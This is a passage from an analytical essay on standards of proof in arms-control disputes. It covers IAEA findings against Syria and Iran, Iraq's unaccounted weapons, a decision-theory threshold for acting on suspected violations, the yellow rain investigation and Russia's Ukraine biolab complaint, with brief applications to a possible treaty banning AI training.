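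This rule is reasonable because a government knows where its uranium is and the inspectors do not, so it can usually answer their questions much more easily than they can find the answers themselves. It also agreed in advance to answer them. If the IAEA needed proof of diversion, a guilty state could avoid a finding by keeping inspectors out. Syria's refusal to cooperate with the OPCW team was poor evidence of who had attacked Ltamenah, but in an IAEA case such a refusal may itself be a breach.

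#### Syria, 2011

The IAEA's finding against Syria rested on more than a failure to cooperate. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. Syria said it was a military site with no nuclear purpose, and cleared away the ruins before inspectors arrived. The inspectors still found particles of chemically processed uranium there. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared, and that June its Board found Syria in non-compliance.

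"Very likely" is not certainty, but it is an estimate about the building itself, which Syria could have tried to refute by producing plans or records. The State Department reports that Syria waited until mid-2024, nearly seventeen years after the bombing, to let inspectors take samples at two of three places suspected of links to the site. The United States continued to hold Syria in violation after Assad fell, because the duty to explain belongs to the state, whoever governs it.

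#### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance as well, with 19 states in favour, 3 against and 11 abstaining, as Murphy (2025), in *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*, reported. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), makes three findings that are easy to run together:

- Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities.
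- The agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.
- Because the agency could not give assurance that the programme was wholly peaceful, the matter fell within the Security Council's competence.

None of these contains a claim that Iran was building a bomb, but the Board had physical evidence to justify its questions. Inspectors had found uranium particles produced by human activity at places Iran had never declared. They concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had kept material or contaminated equipment from it at Turquzabad until 2018, when somebody removed it. The agency did not know where it went. The accounts of some old experiments also had a gap, which the State Department puts at about 30 kilograms of natural uranium.

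Iran called the resolution political. According to Iran International, it said that it had always met its obligations and that no agency report had referred to non-compliance or diversion. This was a fair point about diversion, which the Board had not found, but a weak answer to the rest of the resolution. The agency's Director General had reported that Iran failed to declare material at three locations, and the Board decides whether that amounts to non-compliance. Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna described the case as "prolonged, serious non-compliance" and told the Board that it had to act.

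Israel began bombing Iran the day after the Board's vote, and American aircraft joined in on 22 June, striking three nuclear sites. Israel must have planned an operation of that size long before the vote, so the finding is unlikely to have caused the attack. But a government looking for support could point to it, and few people outside Vienna would have asked whether the Board had found a weapons programme or a failure to answer questions.

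The attacks made Iran's programme much harder to verify. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published what it described as the text of an IAEA report of 13 November 2026. According to this text, the agency stopped inspections when the bombing began and had decided by the end of June 2025 to withdraw all its inspectors for safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with it. Iran and the agency agreed new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled them in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

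In June 2026 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time because it had refused inspectors access to the bombed sites and had not provided updated reports on its nuclear material. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and can veto any action by the Council. After a similar referral in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions.

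Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA Board that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed nuclear sites "materially impossible". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Najafi answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

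Najafi's argument about access is reasonable, because states that bomb a building have little standing to complain that nobody can inspect it. But it does not explain the missing reports, because Iran could write down what it knows about its uranium without letting anyone into the bombed buildings. Iran may fear that such a list would show its enemies where to bomb next. That would be a good reason for secrecy, but the inspectors would still lack the information. Tabnak correctly stresses in its introduction to the November text that the agency's inability to verify does not prove diversion, but that inability does not rule out diversion either.

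### Iraq and the missing anthrax

A burden of proof is fair only if an innocent state could meet it. In November 2002 the UN Security Council, in Resolution 1441, gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply with its disarmament obligations and demanded a complete account of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. False statements or omissions in that account, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach. Iraq replied in December with about 12,000 pages and denied having any banned weapons.

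Some suspicion of Iraq was justified. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and lied to inspectors in the 1990s. It had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records. Inspectors found that the amounts it could prove it had destroyed did not match the amounts it had made or imported.

In February 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, told the Security Council that an Iraqi document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned members not to "jump to the conclusion that they exist", but said he could not exclude the possibility. He said Iraq should either hand over the agent or present credible evidence that it did not exist. Iraq proposed testing the ground where it said it had dumped its anthrax. Blix replied in March that even if the tests could measure the quantity, the results would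 still be open to interpretation.

The nuclear inspectors reached a clearer conclusion that same month, when Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the invading countries sent to look for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It found only some munitions left over from before then.

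Iraq had kept poor records and had a long history of deception, but it did not have the arsenal that its accusers described. By 2003 it could not have proved this quickly, because it had buried much of the proof with the weapons. Saddam Hussein's government made matters worse by cooperating late and grudgingly. Still, the accusers treated gaps in old accounts as evidence of present weapons, when those gaps would have existed whether or not Iraq still had any.

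An AI ban could put a state in Iraq's position, unable to prove that it had destroyed what it was forbidden to keep. Inspectors can count chips and check the total against sales records, much as they weigh uranium. But if a government admits that one of its companies trained a prohibited model and says that every copy has been deleted, it can show inspectors an empty disk, which would not rule out copies elsewhere.

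### How likely must guilt be before others act?

Verbal standards give no reason to prefer one to another. Decision theory offers one, and the American law professor John Kaplan applied it to criminal trials in 1968. Suppose a treaty body must either impose a given penalty or do nothing. It may err by punishing an innocent state, at a loss of *L*₁, or by sparing a guilty one, at a loss of *L*₂. Let *p* be the probability that the accused is guilty.

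If the body punishes, it makes a mistake only when the state is innocent, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*₁. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *L*₂. Punishment is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ < *p* × *L*₂

which rearranges to

*p* > *L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂).

The threshold for finding a state in breach depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Someone who thinks sparing a guilty state is nine times worse than punishing an innocent one should act once the probability of guilt passes 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If they think punishing an innocent state is nine times worse, the threshold is 90 per cent. If they think both mistakes are equally bad, it is 50 per cent, the balance of probabilities.

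Suppose everyone puts the probability of a prohibited training run at 30 per cent in the case of the suspicious warehouse with 1,000 missing chips. For somebody with the 1:9 ratio, punishment has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and inaction has one of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so punishment is clearly better. For somebody with the 9:1 ratio, the losses are 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and punishment looks reckless. So even when people agree about the evidence, someone who most fears that a hidden project will produce a catastrophic superintelligence will want a low standard of proof, while someone who most fears a war between nuclear powers over a mistaken charge will want a high one.

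Suppose that the satellite images and sales records are four times as likely if the host state is cheating as if it is innocent. An analyst who began by thinking cheating as likely as not should now put the probability at 80 per cent, while one who began at 5 per cent should move only to about 17 per cent. Both would have reasoned correctly, so a "reasonable person" standard does not help to choose between them. In practice, the two would probably also disagree about how strong the evidence is.

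In cases that only just pass a 10 per cent threshold, about nine in ten of the accused will be innocent. A state that expects to be punished on such weak evidence gains less by obeying the treaty, since it may be punished anyway. *L*₁ therefore has to include the weaker incentive for every state to comply, as well as the harm to the one state wrongly accused. People who reason from the size of a possible AI catastrophe can easily overlook this effect on compliance.

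### One standard or a rising scale

Both losses depend on the penalty. The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units, and each row compares one remedy with doing nothing.

| Remedy | Loss if the state is innocent (*L*₁) | Loss from not using it on a guilty state (*L*₂) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspection | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Trade sanctions | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Airstrike on the building | 360 | 40 | 90% |

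The main argument for requiring stronger evidence for more severe remedies is that mistakes do more harm. An unnecessary inspection wastes a few days and may expose some trade secrets, while an unnecessary airstrike kills people and could start a war. The International Criminal Court similarly requires stronger evidence to convict than to arrest. The OPCW's response to the Ltamenah report roughly fits this approach. In July 2020 its Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, and ordered inspections of the airbases twice a year, according to The Trench. "Reasonable grounds" seem ample for demands of that kind but would be a poor basis for bombing.

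The threshold does not have to rise with the severity of the response, however. Someone who believes that the building may house a project that could kill everyone will put a far larger number than 40 in the last row. If that number is 3,240, the threshold for the airstrike drops to 10 per cent, well below the one for sanctions. That person would still do better to start with an inspection if there is time, because it does little harm and may settle the question, but a 12-day training run might not leave enough time. Governments that agree on the principle of a rising scale could therefore still disagree completely about where force belongs on it.

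Another good argument for a single standard is that a scale assumes whoever makes the finding also controls what follows from it, which treaty bodies rarely do. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board asked Iran for explanations and access and put off deciding when to report it to the Security Council, but Israel was under no obligation to wait for an answer. If a body lowers its standard because it intends only a mild response, other governments can respond to the same finding more harshly. With one demanding standard for every finding, "violation" would at least always mean the same thing.

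That protection would seriously hinder inspections. If inspectors had to prove a breach before they could demand to see a building, they would seldom get the evidence to prove it. A low standard for everything would be worse, since it would permit force on evidence that justifies only a visit. The rising scale seems the best choice, provided that the body uses different words for different levels of confidence, as Owen did, and states plainly what it has not found. "Iran has not answered our questions" and "Iran is building a bomb" call for different responses, and a reader should be able to tell which the Board has said without relying on the resolution's paragraph numbers. The MIRI draft does not define "credible evidence", so the term could cover the evidence for either claim.

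## What went wrong in the yellow rain investigation?

Iraq's accusers read too much into gaps in its records. Two decades earlier, in the yellow rain affair, American officials had hundreds of witness accounts, physical samples and laboratory results, but others who checked this evidence could not confirm most of it.

On 13 September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of using toxins in Afghanistan and supplying them to its communist allies for use in Laos and Cambodia. He said the United States had found three mycotoxins, or fungal poisons, in material from Southeast Asia. All three were trichothecenes, which come from moulds that grow on grain. Using them in war would break the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and making or supplying them as weapons would break the BWC.

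Haig sent Congress a detailed report in March 1982, and his successor, George Shultz, issued another that November. Together, the reports listed about 400 alleged attacks. Deputy Secretary of State Walter Stoessel separately accused Soviet troops of killing more than 3,000 Afghans with chemical weapons and possibly toxins (Congressional Research Service, 1983). The Soviet government rejected all the accusations, and the US State Department complained that the Soviets and their allies "continue to deny the truth about their illegal activities".

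Most of the reports came from the Hmong, a highland people in Laos. The CIA had recruited them to fight the communists, who attacked Hmong villages after the United States withdrew in 1975. Tens of thousands fled to camps in Thailand, where many described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people ill or killed them. In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge, who were fighting a Vietnamese invasion, made similar claims.

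*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) criticizes the American case in detail. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, was the best-known opponent of that case, so he is hardly neutral, but much of the critique relies on the US government's own telegrams. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) treats the question as unsolved but finds many of the same faults in the American case.

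### The refugees' testimony

In October 1979 four US Army medical specialists went to the Thai camps to interview Hmong refugees. Their interpreters chose only people who said they had witnessed chemical attacks, which left out anyone who might have disputed the stories. The questionnaire began by asking how the person's health had been "prior to this incident" and where they were when it happened, which presupposed an attack. According to Tucker, nearly all the accounts came from two camps run by former officers of the Hmong army, and many refugees hoped that helping the Americans would get them asylum in the West.

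A joint team from the State and Defense Departments began checking the stories in November 1983 and worked in Thailand for three years. It re-interviewed earlier witnesses and looked for others who had been in the same place at the time. One man had claimed he saw attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have done so while fighting in a distant jungle, he said he had heard about them from others. Another man described gassings when others were present but denied them when interviewed alone. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, said he had never seen any sign of one.

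The team also found that three families living ten metres apart could not agree on the date of an alleged attack to within four months. The Hmong reckoned time by seasons, but earlier interviewers had often recorded an exact day. Haig claimed in his report that intelligence showed military activity at the time and place of every reported lethal attack. That match is weak evidence if interviewers had pressed people into naming a day.

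The people interviewed also reported different symptoms. Jeanne Guillemin, an anthropologist who worked with Meselson, reviewed the records of 217 interviews and found that only 8 per cent of those questioned reported bloody vomiting and 10 per cent bloody diarrhoea. Just five people described all the symptoms in Haig's report, which officials had combined from many people's complaints.

Some defenders of the charge argue that the early interviews were more reliable. In 2007 Katz and Singer reanalysed 8,529 pages of declassified documents and other material in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* They consider testimony from 1983 onwards less reliable because refugees knew by then that they could gain by claiming to be victims. But that incentive should have produced more claims, whereas the joint team found people withdrawing theirs.

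### Pollen from the sky

Refugees and soldiers also handed in leaves, bark and stones with yellow spots a few millimetres wide. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined some of this material under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. The same was true of all of the approximately 30 yellow samples there. Scientists in several countries examined at least 100 samples of the yellow spots and powders, and according to Meselson and Robinson, every one was mostly pollen.

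American officials explained the pollen as part of the weapon. In November 1982 Sharon Watson, a military intelligence analyst, told reporters that the toxins entered through the skin while the liquid was wet, and that the dried pollen then carried them into the lungs. She called it a "very clever, clever mixture". But the dried spots did not readily turn into airborne dust, so they would have been a poor way to get poison into the lungs. Officials could have tested this before announcing the theory.

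Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen in the spots came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. Both findings would be very odd for a weapon made in the Soviet Union and sprayed from a tank. In April 1983 Meselson and a colleague brought together 35 government and university experts in Massachusetts, where a botanist suggested telephoning Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. After hearing a description of the spots, Seeley concluded that they were bee droppings.

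Later tests supported him. Bees digest the protein and fat inside a pollen grain and excrete the empty shell. Scientists found these empty shells in a sample that ABC News had obtained. A chemist at Rutgers University had earlier reported trichothecenes in the same sample. Government scientists from six countries could not tell the yellow samples from the droppings of wild Asian honeybees.

Nobody yet knew whether these bees could produce a shower of droppings. In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee expert watched swarms leave their nests near Chiang Mai and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within a few minutes. The bees flew too high for people to see them easily. The State-Defense team went to check, and a shower fell on its doctor and interpreter. Hmong refugees who said they had witnessed attacks identified bee droppings on leaves as the poison.

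Distillations' *The Mystery of Yellow Rain* (2018) describes later research on why the bees make defecation flights. In 1989 a Canadian and a Malaysian scientist weighed hundreds of bees before and after these flights and found that they lost about 20 per cent of their weight. Heat can deform the larvae, and lighter adults produce less of it in the nest.

Bees evidently did not defecate only on rebels fighting Soviet-backed governments, though defenders of the charge argued against the bee explanation as if they did. In 1976 villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu reported a yellow rain, and some thought aircraft had sprayed poison on them. Scientists from Nanjing University found concentrated local pollen and no medical evidence of poisoning, and concluded that bees were responsible. They published this in 1977, but Western investigators heard of it only in 1983.

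Bee droppings explain the spots but not the illnesses or deaths. Many Hmong were hungry, sick, under bombardment, or all three. Blast and smoke can cause vomiting and breathing trouble, and the joint team's doctors repeatedly diagnosed these injuries in people who believed they had been gassed. Meselson and Robinson also accept that troops used riot-control agents such as tear gas. The joint team investigated 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and found no medical confirmation of any.

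### The toxin tests

The idea that the poison was a trichothecene came from the interviews. In July 1981 Watson noticed that the symptoms refugees reported resembled trichothecene poisoning. Chester Mirocha of the University of Minnesota then reported finding three trichothecenes on leaves and stems from Cambodia. Haig's staff compared the symptoms with those of trichothecenes and six known chemical weapons, but not with those of disease, smoke inhalation or blast. The chemistry was not a separate line of evidence, although it looked like one, because the testimony had suggested what the chemists should look for and how to interpret the result.

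Mirocha's laboratory carried out nearly all the tests behind the charge. The amounts were tiny, from 143 parts per million in one yellow sample down to a few parts per billion in some blood and urine. At those levels, residue on glassware can produce a *false positive*, the detection of something that was not in the sample. In four years, Mirocha's group had published more than twenty papers on work with much larger amounts of trichothecenes, including the same toxins it now reported finding. The British and American defence laboratories found that they needed new glassware for every analysis. The table gives the counts from Meselson and Robinson.

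| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Trichothecenes reported |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 of blood and urine | In nearly 40 per cent |
| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 environmental | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental, 20 biomedical | None |
| Swedish Research Institute of National Defence | About 50 | None |

French defence scientists found none either. Many of the negative results came from different samples than Mirocha's, so not all of them directly contradict his findings. The clearest conflict concerns sample C-168-81, yellow material from an alleged attack near Phu Bia. Mirocha reported his highest reading, 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2, in this sample. The US Army and Porton Down each tested a portion of it and could have detected a few parts per million, but neither confirmed his result.

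Watson and others replied that the toxins had broken down before the government laboratories could test for them. Tucker cites a US Navy study in which trichothecenes disappeared from the surface of leaves in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson answer that the pure toxins are stable, and that no experiment has shown them breaking down under the conditions in which the samples were stored. If trichothecenes do vanish from plants within a week, Mirocha's positive results on old plant samples, which supported the accusation, also need explaining. He received one of those samples, C-168-81, seven months after the alleged attack.

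Blood samples also had to be taken soon after exposure. US Army researchers injected monkeys with T-2 and found that its main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning in blood serum for only about six hours. Most of the refugees gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks because they had to walk out of Laos first.

Two results are harder for the critics to dismiss. Mirocha and the Rutgers chemist Joseph Rosen both reported high levels of trichothecenes in tissue from a dead Khmer Rouge soldier, with the highest concentrations in his stomach and gut. Meselson once argued that people might have eaten mouldy grain, but Watson's side said that no known illness in the region came from such food, and that the soldier could have inhaled the toxin and swallowed it. Gary Crocker, the State Department officer who led the inquiry, relies instead on a blood sample. In an interview introduced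 by Zadrozny, he recalls that ABC filmed the sample from the moment it was taken until it was on a plane. Such a film is good protection against someone swapping the blood on the way, but it cannot rule out contamination in the laboratory.

Published accounts differ on how many of the controls, people who had not been attacked, tested positive. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report from the military's own medical intelligence centre that listed 24 positives among 146 controls. Katz and Singer say that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that every control in the US government's investigation was negative. If the first figure is right and both groups had 146 people, 16 per cent of the controls and 18 per cent of the alleged victims tested positive, and the results are close to useless. If Katz and Singer are right about the controls, the results are much stronger evidence of an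 attack. I suspect that someone confused the two groups, because both totals are 146. The samples have been destroyed and cannot be retested, but an audit of the laboratory's records might still find the mistake.

### Pilots, prisoners and secrets

Haig's report also relied on a Lao pilot who had defected to Thailand. He told embassy staff that he had fired rockets that gave off coloured smoke, which he "surmised" was poison. A US Air Force pilot then interviewed him and thought it "very unlikely" that the rockets held chemical weapons. The embassy sent this opinion to Washington in January 1981, more than a year before Haig's report presented the Lao pilot as someone directly involved in chemical warfare.

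If such rockets had existed, some should have failed to explode. More than half of the 60 interviews summarised in the report mentioned rockets, and refugees had brought out many yellow leaves, but nobody recovered an authenticated chemical munition. Tucker records that some Laotian and Vietnamese defectors described Soviet advisers handling chemical weapons. But a retired CIA officer wrote in 2006 that he and his colleagues had questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers and heard of nothing resembling yellow rain. He said the agency's analysts and senior policymakers "did not like the answer".

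American intelligence agencies set out the secret case in February 1982 in the CIA's *Use of Toxins and Other Lethal Chemicals in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan*. They conceded that they had no scientific proof of the Soviet role but found the case "thoroughly convincing". They combined several weak pieces of evidence, which is reasonable if the pieces are independent. But the testimony had shaped both the toxin theory and the search for matching battles, so an error in the interviews could also distort the other evidence. Intercepted messages or satellite images might be better evidence, but much of that material remains secret.

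Nobody has found such bee flights in Afghanistan, so the charge there had a different basis. Shultz's report mentioned T-2 on a Soviet gas mask from near Kabul. The State-Defense team spent two weeks in Pakistan in 1985 but could not reach a scientifically sound conclusion. At his 1991 confirmation hearing to become CIA director, Robert Gates called the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan "false" but did not explain why.

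### What the UN could establish

In December 1980 the UN General Assembly voted to send a group of experts to investigate, led by the Egyptian general Ezmat Ezz. Laos and Vietnam refused to let them visit the alleged sites, so the group relied mainly on interviews with refugees. In its final report of December 1982, the group said it "could not state that these allegations had been proven" but also "could not disregard the circumstantial evidence" that someone might have used a toxic chemical.

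The experts therefore failed to complete even the fact-finding stage and had no basis for attribution. People have since misreported this outcome. Zadrozny, for example, writes that the UN found the accusations false.

The accused governments may have hurt themselves by keeping the experts out. A visit might have led someone to identify bees as the source two years earlier. The Soviet Union instead claimed that American defoliation in Vietnam had let elephant grass spread, and that toxins from fungi on the grass had blown across the region. Scientists found this far-fetched, and it made Moscow look guiltier. The claim shouldn't have counted for much as evidence of guilt, because an innocent government that doesn't know what happened can also invent a bad explanation.

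### The case for an attack

Katz and Singer still think somebody used chemical or toxin weapons. They divided the evidence into twelve blocks, ten of which bore directly on what had happened. They ranked each block by its reliability and by how strongly it supported each of three explanations, then combined the ranks into scores from 0 to 10. Deliberate attacks averaged 7.64, natural causes 5.42 and fabrication 3. They had tried the method on Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law & Order*, where it led to the right culprit.

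They make some fair objections to the bee explanation. About 70 per cent of the reports from Laos mentioned yellow, but only 48 per cent of those from Cambodia and 20 per cent of those from Afghanistan did. A quarter of the alleged attacks did not come from the air. They also say some environmental samples, including some that tested positive for T-2, contained no pollen. This need not contradict the count of 100 pollen samples, which covered only the yellow material, but it means bees cannot account for every sample.

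Katz and Singer's scores are less persuasive. They rated the toxin tests as equally good support for all three explanations, so deliberate attacks came out ahead because of other evidence, much of it refugee testimony. They scored the interviews, the list of attacks and the similarities between the stories separately, which lets the same testimony count more than once. They also treated natural causes and fabrication, which they defined to include honest confusion, as competing explanations, although the critics' explanation combines real bee showers and real illness with mistaken beliefs about what caused them.

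Katz and Singer found that more than 60 per cent of the reports from 1979 to 1982 matched known battles or flights, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have matched by chance. The Hmong around Phu Bia were under frequent attack, so a shower of bee droppings on almost any day might have fallen near a battle.

Even if they are right, their work does not establish Haig's charge, because they say they cannot identify the agent, the intent or the source of the attacks, and that no definitive judgment is possible. Katz, who discloses that she was a consultant to the State Department, has made all the judgments public so that others can change them. The US government had still not retracted the accusation by 2018, according to Distillations. The bee explanation seems right for the yellow spots, and the evidence for toxin weapons is very weak. Still, nobody can rule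 out that some other chemical harmed people somewhere in three wars.

### Sverdlovsk

In the spring of 1979, an accident at a biological weapons facility caused an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, so the yellow rain case was not a reason to dismiss every charge against Moscow. Katz and Singer tested their method on the outbreak, and the method gave the accepted answer. Much of their evidence came from an investigation led by Meselson, himself a critic of the yellow rain charge, which counts against Crocker's description of those critics as "Soviet apologists".

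Crocker also alleges that Meselson once denied the existence of a Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme did exist, and it was enormous and broke the BWC. But a government that breaks a treaty in one way may still be innocent of a particular charge. Kenneth Alibek, a senior official in the programme who defected in 1992, said that the programme stopped developing toxins for the battlefield after 1973 and that he could not imagine large-scale production of mycotoxins without his knowledge. He admitted that he did not know about every part of the programme, so his testimony weakens the yellow rain charge but does not disprove it.

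### Checking before accusing

Meselson and Robinson advise investigators to avoid leading questions, interview witnesses more than once and find others who were there. The State-Defense team did this with six members, including two interpreters, so lack of money hardly explains the earlier failure. They also recommend that tests for tiny traces be done in a laboratory that has never handled the substance in bulk. The laboratory should run blank samples before and after each real one and test matched controls, and a second laboratory should confirm any positive result. Tucker adds that the controls must have eaten the same food as the alleged victims, and American officials had not established that theirs had.

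They also recommend consulting outsiders and inviting criticism. Fifteen months passed between the discovery of pollen at Porton Down and the telephone call to Seeley. The intelligence analysts knew about toxins and weapons but had no particular reason to know about the habits of tropical bees. Seeley, who knew those habits, could explain the pollen from a description alone.

Tucker's main concern is that Haig went public before other laboratories had confirmed the results, which left his officials with a position to defend. When the State-Defense team concluded in 1985 that the information on yellow rain was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions, the government did not publish that finding. Tucker wants states to agree on methods in advance, send investigators who have no stake in the answer, and release the intelligence behind a charge even if that does some harm to their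 sources.

Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, objects that waiting for scientific proof could have led to thousands of deaths if the attacks were real. This is a good argument for raising the alarm early, which does not require claiming to have proof. It does not justify asking leading questions, which saves no time. Tucker sensibly argues that governments may sometimes have to act on uncertain evidence, but that the uncertainty should come from the limits of good methods and not from careless work.

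The United States made some of the same mistakes in August 1998, when it fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Officials said the factory had made the nerve agent VX for Osama bin Laden's organisation, citing a single soil sample that contained a chemical used to produce VX. According to Tucker, no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result, and nobody had collected control samples or verified the chain of custody.

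## How was a treaty's complaint procedure used in the Ukraine biolab claims?

In October 2022, Russia lodged a formal complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention, accusing the United States and Ukraine of illegal biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. It was the first such complaint in the treaty's 47 years in force. The United States had made its yellow rain charge in speeches and reports to Congress, without a formal complaint. Russia had already used the treaty's consultation procedure, which only Cuba had used before, in the summer of 2022. Neither procedure produced a finding, and Russia was still pressing the charge in late 2026.

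### From Georgia to Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left weapons, laboratories and poorly paid weapons scientists scattered across many new states. The United States began a programme that year to secure them, which the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency later funded. Russia was a partner at first. In 1994 it joined the United States, the European Union and Japan in setting up a centre in Moscow that gave former weapons scientists civilian work. In 2010 Russia announced that it would leave the centre.

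Russia's campaign against this work probably began in Georgia in early 2008, a few months before Russia invaded the country, according to Zanders's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (2023). It grew after 2011, when an American-funded public health laboratory opened outside Tbilisi. In 2018, Georgia invited foreign experts to visit the laboratory. Russia declined because such visits have no formal status under the BWC (The Trench, 2022). That was true, but a government that really feared the laboratory would surely have wanted to see inside it.

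Ukraine signed an agreement with the Pentagon in 2005 to keep dangerous germs and expertise away from weapon-makers. Hostile articles about the Ukrainian laboratories began to appear online around 2013, and some described American laboratories encircling Russia. A Bulgarian blogger, Dilyana Gaytandzhieva, published copies of documents that Russia later presented to the UN. One of her articles came out a month before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

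On 6 March 2022, ten days into the war, the Russian government said its forces had found traces of an "emergency clean-up" of a military biological programme paid for by the Pentagon. Ukrainian scientists had been destroying pathogens, as the World Health Organization had advised, in case shelling or untrained soldiers released them. Scientists with no military programme to hide would also have had reason to destroy their samples as an army approached, so the clean-up is poor evidence that such a programme existed.

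### Secrets on an embassy website

Ukraine and the United States say the laboratories are civilian and that they diagnose diseases in people and animals and watch for outbreaks. The laboratories keep collections of germs, some of them dangerous, for comparison and research. The American ambassador to the UN said Ukraine owned and ran them. American money helped rebuild some of the laboratories and paid for joint research.

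Russia compiled a dossier of more than 300 pages and said that many of its documents were classified papers from captured laboratories. Zanders found that many of them, including detailed descriptions of projects and their funding, had been on public websites for years, one of which belonged to the American embassy in Kyiv. Members of Congress had discussed the funding in open hearings. The United States had listed such projects in its reports to BWC members, and in 2004 Ukraine had described its work on infectious diseases to them.

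Publication undermines Russia's claim to have uncovered a secret. If these documents showed a violation, Russia could have raised it years earlier, when its troops were not in Ukraine. Publication does not prove the laboratories innocent, though, because a state could hide weapons work behind published projects.

### Three meetings and a ten-day deadline

Russia first took the charge to the UN Security Council, which discussed it on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May (Quinn 2022, *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*). UN disarmament officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. At the third meeting Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, argued that "only our special military operation" could stop the dangerous work. Russia was therefore using the charge to justify a war it had already started, which gave it a motive to make the charge whether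 or not it was true.

In June Russia invoked Article V of the BWC, which requires members to consult each other and cooperate in solving any problem with the treaty. Review conferences, which members hold about every five years, have added a procedure that lets any member request a formal consultative meeting open to all the others. The treaty's three depositary states (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) must then hold a preparatory meeting within 30 days and the formal one within 60. A member may try private consultations first but does not have to.

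On 13 June Russia sent Washington a diplomatic note with documents attached and asked for an answer within ten days. The United States replied on the tenth day that the documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". It asked for legible copies and promised to respond within 30 days of getting them. According to Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, the United States also complained that the note contained no "actual questions", only assertions about publicly available documents. Russia rejected the request for copies five days later and asked for a formal meeting the day after that.

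The Americans may have replied this way partly to gain time, since officials who recognised the documents as public could presumably have found readable versions. But Russia could have removed the excuse by sending better copies. Nebenzia later told the Security Council that Russia had done everything it could to settle the matter, including bilaterally. But only sixteen days passed between the note and the request for a meeting, and Zanders found no sign that Russia had consulted either country before June.

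### The September meeting

A Hungarian ambassador chaired the consultative meeting, which opened in Geneva on 26 August 2022 with a short procedural session and resumed from 5 to 9 September. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89 participating member states, fewer than half of the treaty's members, along with Syria, which had signed but not joined the treaty. They met in private and kept no summary record, but states published more than 70 papers of their own.

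The table lists the main points of Russia's case. The replies about germs, animals and drones come from *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022* (Liddle, 2022), a speech by the British ambassador that drew on an analysis by his government's experts.

| Russia's claim | Evidence offered | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A research institute held too many germs for peaceful work | 422 "storage units" of cholera and 32 of anthrax, with no recent mass outbreaks in Ukraine | Ukraine had 32 incidents of anthrax infection between 1997 and 2022 and a cholera epidemic in 1994–95, and laboratories also prepare for diseases from elsewhere |
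| Scientists studied birds and bats as a means of delivering weapons | A research proposal on bird flu and a slide about infections from bats | Many countries, including Russia, study how wild animals spread disease |
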